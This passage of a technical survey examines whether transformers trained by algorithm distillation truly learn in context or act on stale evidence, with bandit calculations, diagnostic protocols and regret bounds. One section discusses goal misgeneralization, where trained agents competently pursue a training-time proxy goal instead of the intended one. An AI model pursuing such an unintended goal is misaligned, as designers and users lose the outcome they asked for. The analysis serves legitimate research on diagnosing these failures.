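Laskin and colleagues conclude that the transformer learned a "policy improvement operator", a general procedure for turning the behaviour in its context into something better. A much simpler rule would also do well in Dark Room: if the context contains a reward, return to where it was found, and otherwise wander. The goal never moves within a lifetime, so a single reward is enough to identify it. If the model also acts as clumsily as the agent in its context appears to, the rule produces gradual improvement too. The rule can also explain why the expert-only model failed. Experts reach the goal in every episode, so their histories contain no example of what to do when no reward comes, and a model trained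 on them might keep walking to a goal from its training data.

The two readings have different consequences when the goal moves. If the context holds the last three episodes, or 60 steps, an agent that returns to where it last found a reward will keep going to the old cell for three episodes. It will start searching only when that reward has dropped out of its context. With a context of 100 episodes, it would not start searching for 100 episodes. Such an agent could pass every fixed-goal test in Dark Room without being able to notice that the goal has moved.

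Defenders of the stronger reading can point to Watermaze, where the agent has to navigate from images and there are infinitely many possible goals. This makes navigation harder, but remembering one success may still be enough to locate the platform. Dark Key-to-Door is more informative because the agent starts from a random cell, so it cannot succeed by replaying the same moves and has to work out the direction to the goal from wherever it is. Even so, remembering two locations is enough. A more modest defence is that narrow tasks can't settle what transformers can learn. Sequence models are good at simulating the processes behind their data, and a crude learning algorithm is one such process.

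The transformer's speed is also not good evidence that it was copying its latest good episode. It learned faster than its source, and a faithful imitation of a slow learner should be slow, but the compressed histories it was trained on are enough to explain the difference. Laskin and colleagues point out that when 100 copies of an agent learn together, the record of each copy shows improvement over relatively few steps, and the transformer imitates one such record. They also trained a model on every tenth episode from a single agent's history, and it too learned faster than the source.

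Later work narrows the dispute a little. Lee and colleagues gave a decision-pretrained transformer and an algorithm distillation model a fixed dataset of random behaviour from a 10 by 10 Dark Room, with an average total reward of 1.1. The decision-pretrained transformer scored 61.5 on average and went straight to the goal whenever the dataset contained a visit to it. The algorithm distillation model did worse. The unamended rule does not fit this result, because an agent that simply returned to the last reward should have done about as well as the decision-pretrained transformer. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, since algorithm distillation teaches a model to behave somewhat better than its context, which may be far from the best possible. The amended rule, under which clumsy contexts lead to clumsy behaviour, predicts much the same result.

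In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a study of how transformers solve such tasks internally, the trained agent could reach the goal equally well from places it had seen only before the first reward and from places it had seen only after the last. An agent that replayed the steps leading up to a reward would have had trouble with the second kind of place. This suggests that the model relates places to one another, in something like a map. But a map can also be out of date, and after a change the agent would use it to take an efficient route to the wrong cell.

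There is also direct evidence that a frozen transformer can run a reinforcement learning algorithm. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) tests a transformer that computes the updates of SARSA, a standard method that revises the estimated value of each action using the reward and the value of the next action. The test task, which was outside the training distribution, was to reach a goal on a 3 by 3 grid with a penalty for stepping on the centre cell. After 100 updates, each based on 20 new steps, the transformer's policy reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as SARSA itself. The best possible policy took 4.50 steps and random movement took 52.84. The set-up was favourable, because the transformer's output served as an explicit set of parameters for the next round and a fixed rule turned these into actions. The result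 shows that a transformer can compute these updates, but it leaves open what Laskin and colleagues' models had learned.

Moving the goal partway through a lifetime would be the most useful experiment for separating the two readings. If the agent returns to the site of its last reward, doubling the length of the context should double the time it spends visiting the old cell. If it runs a learning algorithm, each unrewarded visit should make the next one less likely, well before the last reward leaves the context. This test would not be conclusive by itself, since a learner that averages all its visits would also adapt more slowly with a longer context. Unreliable rewards would help separate the readings too. If one cell gives a reward on 80 per cent of visits and another on 30 per cent, and the latest reward came from the second, an agent that returns to the last reward will choose the worse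 cell, while one that compares rates will choose the better. A model trained only on Dark Room could also be tested on a task with a key and a door, where success would be hard to explain by a rule about one remembered location.

Even a model that runs a real learning algorithm could respond slowly to change. Suppose the algorithm moves its estimate for A a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new outcome. If the estimate starts at 0.9, its average value $n$ pulls after the drop is $0.1 + 0.8(1-\alpha)^n$. This reaches 0.5 after about 7 pulls if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and after 69 if $\alpha$ is 0.01, however long the earlier history was. A model that imitates this algorithm faithfully would have the same delay.

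*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) identifies a general weakness of algorithm distillation. The source algorithms change their policies gradually, in some cases by design, so they repeat poor actions for a while after discovering something better, and the transformer learns to do the same. To address this, Son, Lee and Kim also train the transformer to predict rewards and next observations. Before each move, it samples several candidate actions, simulates where they lead, and takes the first step of the path with the highest predicted return. This outperformed plain algorithm distillation in grid and robotics tasks with much less interaction. However, none of the tasks changed during testing, and the model bases its predictions on the same context. If the goal moves and the model still predicts a reward at the old location,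 it will plan a path there.

The strongest reply to the imitation argument is that a model copies whatever its training histories contain. If the task changes during those histories and the source algorithm recovers, the histories will include thousands of examples of recovery, which the model can also learn to imitate. So this mechanism also depends on training, especially the choice of source algorithm, which sets the pace of recovery. The task matters too, because if the goal never moves and always gives a reward, returning to where the last reward was found works as well as learning.

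### An improvement the agent never sees

Averaging and imitation delay the agent's response to failures that are already in the context. In the reverse of the running example, A's success rate is 0.1, the agent has rightly moved to B, and A's rate then rises to 0.9. B still succeeds half the time, so the agent can discover the change only by pulling A again.

Suppose one pull of A is enough to reveal its true rate, and the agent makes such a check every $k$ steps. While A is still bad, each check costs $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, which comes to $0.4/k$ per step. A improves with probability $h$ at each step. When it does, the agent is on average halfway between two checks, so it stays with B for another $k/2$ steps and loses $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ on each of them. The total cost per step is therefore about

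$$C(k) = \frac{0.4}{k} + \frac{0.4\,hk}{2}, \qquad \text{smallest at } k^\star = \sqrt{2/h}.$$

For a hazard rate of 0.01, the best interval between checks is about 14 steps. A takes 100 steps to improve on average, and in that time the agent makes about seven checks and loses 2.8 on them. It then takes about seven steps to discover the improvement, and loses another 2.8. An agent that never checks loses 0.4 on every step while A stays good, or 40 over a hundred steps.

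In the example, a single pull of A gives strong but not conclusive evidence of whether A is good. For a Bayesian learner that knows the two rates and the hazard rate, a success after 14 steps away raises the probability that A is good to nearly 0.6, enough to justify another pull. If A has improved, the check will still fail one time in ten, and the agent will then go back to B for another 14 steps.

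The best interval between checks grows as changes become rarer, from 45 steps at a hazard rate of 0.001 to infinity at a rate of zero. An agent trained only on fixed tasks therefore loses reward in training each time it checks A again after becoming confident that A is worse.

Classical bandit algorithms show this effect. The upper confidence bound algorithm, which generated the bandit histories for Laskin and colleagues, adds a bonus to the average reward of each option it has rarely tried. In a standard version, the bonus for A is $\sqrt{2\ln t / n_A}$, where $n_A$ is the number of times A has been pulled in $t$ steps. If A has averaged 0.1 and B is known to give 0.5, the algorithm tries A again only when the bonus exceeds 0.4. This keeps $n_A$ near $12.5 \ln t$, so the gap between checks is about $t/12.5$, which is 80 steps around step 1,000 and 800 steps around step 10,000. The rule doesn't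 include the hazard rate, so the algorithm checks A less and less often however fast the environment is changing.

*Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress* (2019) used bandit algorithms to choose among settings that modify how a game-playing agent behaves while it learns. The best setting changes as the agent improves. Two of the algorithms, upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling, sometimes did significantly worse than choosing at random, apparently because they committed early to settings that helped only at the beginning. A bandit algorithm designed for changing rewards did at least as well as those two in most of the games.

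Pretrained transformers may be even more likely to keep acting on old evidence. In *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), a transformer trained on optimal actions lost less reward over 100 steps than classical algorithms did on every task. The paper attributes this partly to greedier behaviour, as the model explored little and quickly settled on the option that looked best. This helps over a short run in a fixed environment, but it would be a handicap if an option the model had dismissed could become the best one.

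However, suitable training makes checking worthwhile. A model trained by reinforcement learning over whole lifetimes that contain changes gets more reward if it rechecks A at sensible intervals. A decision-pretrained transformer trained on changing tasks would also retry A now and then, because it samples from its posterior. For the first few steps after a failed check, the chance that A has improved is about $h$ times the number of steps since, so the next check comes after about $\sqrt{\pi/(2h)}$ steps on average. The optimal interval depends on the hazard rate in the same way. Because the model's intervals vary at random, it loses about 6.4 per improvement in A, compared with 5.7 for regular checks every 14 steps. This assumes that the model has learned the right hazard rate. It also doesn't show whether language models would recheck without such training.

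The task itself causes the missing evidence, because a bandit shows only the reward of the option the agent chose. An investor, by contrast, can see the price of shares she doesn't own, so she doesn't need to buy them to learn that they have risen. In a bandit, training determines whether and how often the agent checks other options, and using a transformer rather than another network with memory makes little difference. Filtering old failures out of the history may give the agent a reason to try A again, but it still risks a lower reward when it does. Even on the best schedule of regular checks, the agent in this simplified problem loses $0.4\sqrt{2h}$ of reward per step, or about 0.057 when the hazard rate $h$ is 0.01.

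## How acting on stale evidence looks, and how to test for it

Averaging, imitation and a lack of fresh evidence can all keep an agent on the wrong option. They can look the same to an observer, who sees only what the agent chose and what it received. Run and Ding therefore sort failures by their symptoms and match each failure with a change to the context that should reveal it.

### Symptoms after a change

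The most familiar symptom is that the agent repeats whatever used to work, which Run and Ding call stale imitation. The agent does well before the change and recovers slowly or not at all afterwards. In a maze whose goal has moved, it takes an efficient route to the goal's old cell. An evaluator can provoke this failure by adding the best runs from before the change to a context that already contains some evidence from after it. If reward falls, the old runs are changing the agent's behavior for the worse.

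In other cases the agent responds to the new rewards, but late. Run and Ding call this context inertia. The delay grows with the length of the old record, even when the new evidence stays the same. The learner that averages all its pulls of A is an extreme case, since its delay in the running example equals the length of its earlier history. An agent that copies its best past run may not show this growth, because one excellent run can mislead it as much as fifty can.

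When the meaning of the actions changes, an agent relying on stale evidence plans sensibly but makes the wrong moves. Suppose the symbols for left and right are swapped in a maze. To reach a target on its left, the agent chooses the symbol that used to mean left and moves right, away from the target. An agent with stale evidence about the goal would instead move competently towards the wrong place. To check that the agent's evidence about the actions is stale, the evaluator can describe the new meanings in the input. If the agent then succeeds, it can act on the new meanings and had only failed to infer them from the outcomes of its moves.

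Some agents treat several regimes as one, which Run and Ding call mode collapse. If A's success rate alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 over long periods of equal length, A succeeds half the time overall, so a learner that pools all its pulls rates A about equal to B in both kinds of period. Settling on either option earns 0.5 per pull on average, while following the changes would earn 0.7. An agent that settles on B never sees a sudden drop in reward, so the failure isn't visible in the reward curve. An evaluator can detect it only by scoring each regime separately and finding the same behaviour in periods that call for different choices.

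The opposite error is to discard too much evidence. An agent may recover well from the first change and then do badly when the old regime returns, because it has discarded evidence that is useful again. Run and Ding test for this with a schedule that switches from one regime to another and back. They compare the agent with a version that still has the records of the first regime. If a maze's goal returns to an earlier cell, an agent with those records can try that cell first, while an agent without them may have to search the whole maze again. A policy that reads only the latest few steps can do very well on every one-way change and still fail this test.

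These symptoms can occur together. Agents that summarise their history or search old records can also fail in other ways. For instance, a summary may leave out the single reward that revealed the change.

### Failures that look similar

A model that scores poorly after a change may be relying on old evidence, or it may never have learned to perform the new task. The simplest check is to start it in the new regime with an empty context. If it still does badly there after plenty of experience, stale evidence is not the main problem.

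The agent may also lack evidence of the change because it explores too little, as when A improves while the agent is pulling B. An evaluator can check this by pulling A for the agent and adding the results to its context. Suppose A has succeeded on 10 of 100 pulls and its rate then rises to 0.9. The evaluator adds 20 new pulls, 18 of them successes. The learner that averages everything now estimates A's rate at 29/122, or 0.24, and wrongly stays with B even though it has the evidence it needs. The Bayesian learner that allows for a one per cent chance of change would return to A after two successes in a row, so if it had stayed with B until then, it was only because it lacked information.

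The model's preference for A may also come from its weights. If A was nearly always the better option in training, the model could learn to pick A whatever its context contains, and filtering the context would not fix this. An evaluator can test for it by varying the context. If the model still picks A when the context records only failures for A, old successes in the context are not the cause.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

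An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard it can be to tell a habit in the weights from stale context. The paper describes trained models that competently pursue a goal that worked well in training but is not the one their designers intended. One of its examples is a game on a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and each collision with a monster gives a reward of -1. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision has no penalty and destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield gives no reward. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

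Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, after which shields were useless. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though they still collected some apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered grids without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random. The averages cover eight agents for each training length, with 100 test episodes per agent.

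The rules of the game never changed, although the behaviour looks like stale imitation. By succeeding, the agents reached a situation that was rare in their training. They didn't need memory to recognise it, because every observation showed the whole grid, so they could see that there were no monsters. The natural explanation is that collecting shields was a habit stored in the weights, formed in episodes where doing so was nearly always sensible.

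Context is still a possible cause. Shah and colleagues describe a network with an LSTM layer for another game, and the only change they mention for the grid game is a simpler image-processing component. The grid agents therefore probably had the LSTM too, and its hidden state could have carried traces of the earlier monsters. The short episodes also never ran the LSTM for more than 25 steps, so running it longer could have disturbed the behaviour by itself. The success of the agents with longer training doesn't show which explanation is right, since longer episodes could have changed the habit, the use of memory, or both.

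Swapping the agent's history would be a better test. The evaluator would run the same agent twice on the same monster-free grid, starting once with the hidden state from 20 steps among monsters and once with the hidden state from 20 steps on a grid that never had any. Both histories are shorter than a training episode, and the agent's position, number of shields and remaining items would be identical. If the agent went for shields only after the history with monsters, the context would be responsible. If it did so equally after both, the weights would be responsible, and a partial difference would suggest that both contribute. Clearing the hidden state would be less reliable, because in training a blank state always came at the start of an episode with five monsters.

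Another of Shah and colleagues' examples is easier to diagnose. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. In the test, the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy. The tendency to follow must have come from training, because the new partner was unreliable from the start of the test and the context contained no earlier period in which following it had been rewarded. The failure still resembles context inertia, since the agent could observe the repeated penalties and didn't change its behaviour. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of competence and did less damage.

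*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses the concept and illustrates it with an agent that learns to go to the end of a level when the reward was for collecting a coin. Shah and colleagues reproduced this case and also made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by accident on its way to the end. An evaluator can apply the same reasoning to a record of past interaction by removing the old part of the context. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, that behaviour did not depend on the old evidence.

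### Why the usual scores miss the difference

According to Run and Ding, many evaluations measure average improvement or performance on new tasks. Neither measure can identify an agent that acts on stale evidence.

Suppose the running example lasts 1,000 pulls and A drops after pull 900. An agent that never leaves A expects 810 successes before the drop and 10 after it, or 820 in total. A second agent switches to B as soon as A drops, but picks the worse option on one pull in ten throughout. It expects 774 successes before the drop and 46 after it, which is also 820. The best possible total is 860, so both agents look good and both have a dynamic regret of 40. Only a plot of reward over time shows that the second agent adapts to the change and the first doesn't.

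Tests on new stable tasks have a different weakness, because an agent loses nothing by trusting old and new evidence equally. The learner that averages everything could pass a test on any number of bandits with unfamiliar but fixed rates, yet still need about 100 pulls to stop choosing A after the drop. Conversely, Run and Ding point out that a model may cope with recurring changes in a narrow family of environments and still generalise poorly to new ones.

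### The paired test

A more informative test gives one agent several versions of the same context. Run and Ding propose a protocol of this kind but report no results from it, so their survey doesn't show how common each failure is in trained transformers. In a slightly simplified form, an evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. Choose one thing to change, such as A's success rate, and build up a record in the old regime that is useful there.
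2. Make the change and collect a fixed set of observations from the new regime.
3. Prepare three contexts that all end with these new observations. In the first, the old record comes before them. In the second, neutral filler of the same length takes the place of the old record. The third starts at the change point and contains only the new observations. An empty context serves as a baseline.
4. Keep the weights frozen, present each context with the same current situation, and record the agent's choice. Then let the agent continue from each context and record its rewards.
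5. Repeat the comparison with different random seeds and different amounts of old evidence.

Fixing the new observations in advance separates how the agent uses evidence from how it collects it. If the agent gathered its own observations in each version, it would see few failures in versions where it left A early and many in versions where it stayed with A.

The filler controls for length, because a longer input could make a model perform worse whatever it contains. But filler may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Run and Ding also suggest replacing the old record with an equally long one from the current regime, although this gives the agent extra evidence and makes its decision easier. They recommend using old evidence that was strong in its own regime, such as a run with a high reward, because an agent can easily ignore weak evidence and the test would then understate the risk.

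The learner that averages everything provides an example of a clear result. It again estimates A's rate as $(s+1)/(N+2)$ for $s$ successes in $N$ pulls. The old record is the usual 100 pulls with 90 successes, and the new observations are 20 pulls of A after the drop, with 2 successes.

| Context | Record of A | Estimate | Choice | Expected reward per pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record and new pulls | 92 of 120 | 0.76 | A | 0.1 |
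| Filler and new pulls | 2 of 20 | 0.14 | B | 0.5 |
| Cut at the change point | 2 of 20 | 0.14 | B | 0.5 |
| Empty | none | 0.50 | either | 0.3 if it picks at random |

The old record makes the learner pick A and lose 0.4 per pull. Without that record it chooses correctly, so it can perform the new task and has no fixed habit of choosing A. Failure to explore can't explain the result either, because the evaluator supplied the new pulls.

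As context inertia predicts, the learner's choice depends on the amount of old evidence. With ten old pulls, nine of them successes, the estimate for A is 12/32, or 0.38, and the learner still picks B. With 20 old pulls and 18 successes, the estimate reaches 0.5, and with more old pulls at the same 90% success rate, the learner picks A. The Bayesian learner that allows for change picks B with or without the old record, provided the last few pulls were failures.

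If an agent does badly with the old record and with the filler but well with the cut context, the problem is probably the length or format of the input. If it does badly even with the cut context, old evidence can't be the whole explanation, and the evaluator has to check for other failures that look similar. If it does well with all three contexts, it may have learned to discount old evidence, or it may only ever use the last few steps. A schedule that returns to the first regime can distinguish between these two.

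### Two measures

Stale-context sensitivity is the expected reward that an agent loses when stale evidence joins the valid evidence in its context:

$$S_{\text{stale}} = J(\text{valid}) - J(\text{valid and stale}).$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward over a stated number of steps, and the sensitivity depends on that number. Over the next 20 pulls, the averaging learner's expected number of successes is 10 without the old record and 2 with it, so its sensitivity is 8, or 0.4 per pull. Over the next 100 pulls, the expected number is 50 without the record. With the record, it is 18, because the learner stays on A for about 80 more pulls before moving to B. The sensitivity is then 32, or 0.32 per pull.

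A model that ignores its context has a sensitivity of zero however badly it acts, so sensitivity means little without the reward. Old evidence can also help and harm at the same time. After a maze's goal moves, knowing the layout still helps, which may hide the harm from the old rewards. Masking the old rewards while keeping the old moves would separate the two effects.

Recovery time measures how long the damage lasts. Run and Ding compare the agent's performance with the best possible, both averaged over a short window of steps. For a change at step $\tau$, the recovery time is the smallest $k \ge 0$ for which

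$$\bar{J}_{\text{agent}}(\tau+k) \ge \alpha\,\bar{J}_{\text{best}}(\tau+k).$$

Here $\bar{J}(t)$ is the average expected performance per step over the window that begins at step $t$, and $\alpha$ is the share of the best possible performance that counts as recovery. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and a window of ten pulls, the agent in the running example must pull B at least nine times in the window to count as recovered. The averaging learner stops pulling A after about 100 pulls, so its recovery time is about 99. The Bayesian learner that allows for change recovers within two or three pulls on average.

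If the threshold is too low, an agent can count as recovered without adapting. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, an agent that never leaves A would count as recovered immediately, because A's rate of 0.1 is a fifth of B's 0.5. Measuring recovery by the rewards from a single run instead of expected performance also introduces noise. An agent that always pulls B has a 38 per cent chance of falling short of the 0.9 threshold in any given window of ten pulls.

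Averaging over many runs reduces this noise but can hide complete failures. If nine agents in ten move to B immediately and the tenth never leaves A, their average reward after the drop is 0.46 per pull, or 92 per cent of the best possible. The averaged curve therefore has a recovery time of zero. It is safer to calculate each agent's recovery time from the known payoff rates of the options it chose, and to report how many agents never recovered.

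## Can a transformer represent forgetting, and learn it?

The standard ways for a bandit algorithm to forget are to discount old observations, keep only a recent window, or restart when a test suggests a change. Run and Ding treat all three as ways for a frozen model to estimate which parts of its context are still valid. A transformer can represent each of them through its attention weights over the context. Showing that training will produce those attention weights is harder.

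### A penalty on age

An attention head scores each earlier item by how well it matches what the head is looking for, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Forgetting takes one extra term, a penalty proportional to the item's age:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i - \beta a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j - \beta a_j)}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the match score, $a_i$ is the item's age in steps, and $\beta$ is the penalty per step. If the head matches pulls of A, they all have the same $s_i$, and their weights are proportional to $\lambda^{a_i}$ with $\lambda = e^{-\beta}$. A penalty of 0.105 gives a decay factor $\lambda$ of 0.9. The head then outputs an average of A's rewards in which each pull counts nine tenths as much as the one after it. An algorithm that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome computes the same average.

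The head therefore responds to the drop in A as quickly as such an algorithm does. After 7 pulls, its expected estimate of A's rate falls to 0.48, just below B's rate of 0.5.

Forgetting makes the estimate noisier in stable periods. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision, is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. For exponential weights with decay factor $\lambda$, it approaches $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ as observations accumulate. When $\lambda = 0.9$, this limit is 19, however long the stable period lasts.

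| Decay factor | Pulls after the drop until A's estimate is below 0.5 | Effective sample | Standard error when A pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 19 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 39 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 | 0.02 |

The noise matters more when the alternative is closer in value. With B at 0.5, an estimate of 0.9 for A falls below B only after six failures in a row, which almost never happens while A is good. If B were at 0.8, two failures in a row would be enough, because they lower the estimate to 0.73, and the agent would leave the better option fairly often.

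A penalty on age also doesn't make the agent try A again. While the agent pulls B, all the pulls of A age together, so their relative weights stay the same and the estimate for A remains at 0.48. To detect that its evidence about A is old, the model needs a second quantity, such as the sum of the decayed weights on the pulls of A before they are scaled to add up to one. With a decay factor of 0.9, that sum is about 10 while the agent is pulling A and falls to 0.05 after 50 pulls of B. A softmax head can approximate this sum by comparing the pulls of A with an item whose score doesn't decay.

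Several heads can do better than one. Suppose a fast head uses a decay factor of 0.8 and a slow head uses 0.99. Five pulls after the drop, their expected estimates are 0.36 and 0.86, a gap about five times the fast head's usual error. A later layer could use the slow estimate while the two agree and the fast one when they disagree. This simple form of change detection, which a single fixed decay factor cannot provide, would keep an effective sample of about 199 in stable periods and still allow a quick response to the drop.

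### Gates, and what training does with them

Linear attention is a cheaper variant that leaves out the exponential and the scaling. It can therefore compress the whole past into a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size. A gated version multiplies this matrix by a number $g_t$ at each step before adding the new item:

$$S_t = g_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output} = S_t q_t.$$

The vector $k_t$ describes what the new item can be matched on, $v_t$ is the content to store, and $q_t$ describes what to retrieve now. With $g_t = 1$ the model never forgets, and with a constant gate $\lambda$ below 1 it forgets exponentially. If the gate depends on the current input, a single value near zero effectively restarts the model by erasing everything before it. *Gating is Weighting* (Li, Fazel and colleagues, 2025) shows that several layers of gated linear attention can implement a general class of weighted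 gradient descent, which fits a rule to the examples while giving some more weight than others.

*Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* (2026) points out that items stored in a matrix of fixed size interfere with one another, especially in long sequences. The model therefore has to balance protecting old content against taking in new content. An ordinary transformer still has the old items in its context, so a strong enough match can outweigh the penalty on age. With a penalty of 0.105 per step, an item 100 steps old needs a match score 10.5 higher than a new item's to receive the same weight.

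All this concerns what attention can represent. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, study what training finds once a decay is in place. Their prompts contain $n$ pairs of an input vector $x_i$ and a number $y_i = \langle w_i, x_i\rangle$, and the model has to predict the number for a new input. The hidden vector $w_i$ drifts from one pair to the next:

$$w_i = \gamma w_{i-1} + e_i,$$

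where $e_i$ is random noise and $\gamma$ is below 1. The smaller $\gamma$ is, the sooner an old pair loses its relevance. The model is one layer of linear attention with the same decay factor $\lambda$ at every step.

Qin and colleagues prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches the lowest possible average loss for such a layer. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of prompts and a particular kind of starting point, although random starting points also worked in their experiments. They also derive the exact error at this minimum. Under some simplifying approximations, the error is lowest when $\lambda$ equals $\gamma$, so the model should forget at the same rate as the environment drifts. They caution that the best $\lambda$ may differ in general.

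The same calculation gives the size of the benefit. With the paper's main settings (100 pairs, ten-dimensional inputs and a noise variance of 0.01), and assuming that $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the inputs have unit variance, the mean squared error is about 0.67 with a decay factor of 0.9 and about 0.98 with no decay. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.03, so without decay the single layer gains almost nothing from its 100 examples.

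The paper's comparison with two classical methods for tracking drifting quantities is less informative. At $\gamma = 0.95$, least mean squares had an error of 1.01 and recursive least squares had an error of 0.89, both higher than the gated layer's. But each method used one fixed setting for every rate of drift, and they were weak baselines. At $\gamma = 0.85$, recursive least squares had an error of 0.375, slightly worse than the 0.360 from always predicting zero.

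Adding layers reduced the error further. Qin and colleagues suggest that different layers track the drift at different speeds, but they have no theory for this case. They also replaced the attention in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with linear attention and trained it to classify film reviews from up to 20 labelled examples. The version with a decay factor of 0.9 was more accurate than the one without decay. They attribute this to changes in real-world data. This seems unlikely here, because the rule for labelling a review as positive or negative doesn't change between examples. The decay may have helped for some other reason, such as keeping the entries of the stored matrix from growing with the number of examples.

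Jiang, Qin and Zhu (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Non-Stationary MIMO Equalization*, study a radio receiver with several antennas that has to recover a signal while the channel keeps changing. They report that attention modelled on classical adaptive algorithms substantially improved adaptation.

Qin and colleagues describe the preference for recent items as learnable, but in their analysis they choose $\lambda$ in advance and training adjusts only the other weights. Their theorem therefore shows that training makes good use of an existing decay, but not that training would produce the decay, or a gate that closes at a change point. The task is also easier than the running example because the drift is gradual and the model is given the correct answer for every example, whatever it predicts.

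### Running several learners and restarting them

A fixed decay makes the estimate noisier throughout stable periods. An agent that detects changes and restarts can instead use everything since the last restart, so its estimate keeps getting more precise. The difficulty is then choosing how sensitive the test for change should be. A sensitive test sometimes throws away good evidence after bad luck, while an insensitive one leaves the agent with stale evidence for longer.

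Chen, Ito and Imaizumi base their theorem on MASTER, an algorithm of this kind that Wei and Luo published in 2021. MASTER takes an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the base algorithm, and runs many copies of it for different lengths of time. Each copy starts without any history. When several copies are scheduled for the same step, the one with the shortest run chooses the action.

The schedule randomly starts copies of the base algorithm that run for different lengths of time. In a block of 1,024 steps, a copy that lasts 64 steps can start at 16 different points. If the base algorithm's average error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps, a copy starts at each of these points with probability 1/4, so about four such copies run. Copies that last a single step have 1,024 possible starts, each with probability 1/32, so about 32 of them run.

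The short copies can detect an improvement that the agent would otherwise miss. Suppose A has recovered to 0.9 while a long-running copy stays with B. A new copy has no record of A's bad period, so it tries A and collects more reward than the long-running copy's estimates allowed. MASTER's first test checks for this pattern. Its second test checks whether the rewards since the start of the block fall well short of the algorithm's estimates, as they would when A drops. If either test detects a change, MASTER discards its history and starts again.

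Chen and colleagues construct a transformer that imitates this procedure. It receives several copies of the record, one for each length of run. Attention heads and feedforward layers produce random numbers from the data, mask the copies that are not scheduled, and select the one with the shortest run from the rest. When a test detects a change, the network multiplies its stored totals by zero. The architecture is modified to handle the record step by step and apply the tests between steps. Chen and colleagues also sketch a version for a standard transformer, but leave a more elegant proof to future work.

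### What the regret theorem proves

The theorem concerns a transformer that acts for $T$ rounds after training on $N$ recorded runs. For every round of every run, the base algorithm supplies an action, and training makes the transformer assign high probability to it. The theorem requires two assumptions.

The first is that the base algorithm works well in an almost stable environment. At each round it must estimate, as a number between 0 and 1, the reward it can obtain. As long as little has changed, this estimate must not fall far below the best available reward, and on average it must not exceed the rewards received by more than a margin that shrinks over time. Wei and Luo showed that many reinforcement learning algorithms satisfy this.

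The second is that some transformer can approximate the base algorithm closely enough that the logarithms of their action probabilities differ by less than $\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem strong, but they point to earlier proofs for Thompson sampling and for LinUCB, a version of the upper confidence bound algorithm for rewards that depend linearly on each action's features.

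With high probability, the dynamic regret is then at most of order

$$T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{N}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right) + \varepsilon K T + \min\left\{\sqrt{JT},\; \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The symbols that have not yet appeared are these:

- $K$ is the number of actions.
- $J$ is one plus the number of changes in the rewards, so it counts regimes.
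- $\Delta$ is the total amount of change in the rewards, the quantity that Besbes and colleagues limit with their budget.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the distribution ratio, which measures how differently the trained transformer and the base algorithm act over a whole run. It is 1 if they act identically.
- $\mathcal{N}$ is the covering number, which counts how many clearly different policies the transformer could represent.
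- $\delta$ is the permitted probability that training produces a bad result.

The final term is the regret of MASTER itself and matches the best achievable rate. Its two expressions suit different patterns of change. A few large jumps in the rewards keep $\sqrt{JT}$ small. If the rewards instead change a little at every round, $J$ is as large as $T$, but $\Delta$ may still be small. The other terms measure how far the transformer falls short of the algorithm it imitates. With enough training runs and a small enough $\varepsilon$, they shrink until the final term dominates.

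This result answers the claim that a transformer's architecture prevents it from forgetting. Under its assumptions, some set of weights makes the transformer discard old evidence after a change and achieve the best possible rate of regret. These weights don't depend on the number or size of the changes, because MASTER doesn't require that information.

### How far the theorem reaches

With 10,000 rounds and five regimes, and so four changes, $\sqrt{JT}$ is $\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 224. If each change moves the rewards by 0.8, the other expression in the minimum is about 784, so the minimum is about 224. That is a loss of only about 0.022 per round.

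The learning term is much larger. Even if we make the bound more favourable by setting the distribution ratio to 1 and dropping the logarithm, the constants and $\varepsilon$, the term is still $T^2/\sqrt{N}$, or $10^8/\sqrt{N}$. It falls to 224 only when $N$, the number of training runs, reaches about 200 billion, with 10,000 rounds in each run. With 100,000 runs, the term would be about 316,000, but an agent can lose at most 10,000 in 10,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1.

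These figures come from an upper bound, so they show how much data would make the guarantee useful but don't prove that a transformer needs that much. The factor of $T^2$ comes from a general worst-case argument about imitation, and a real model may learn from far fewer runs.

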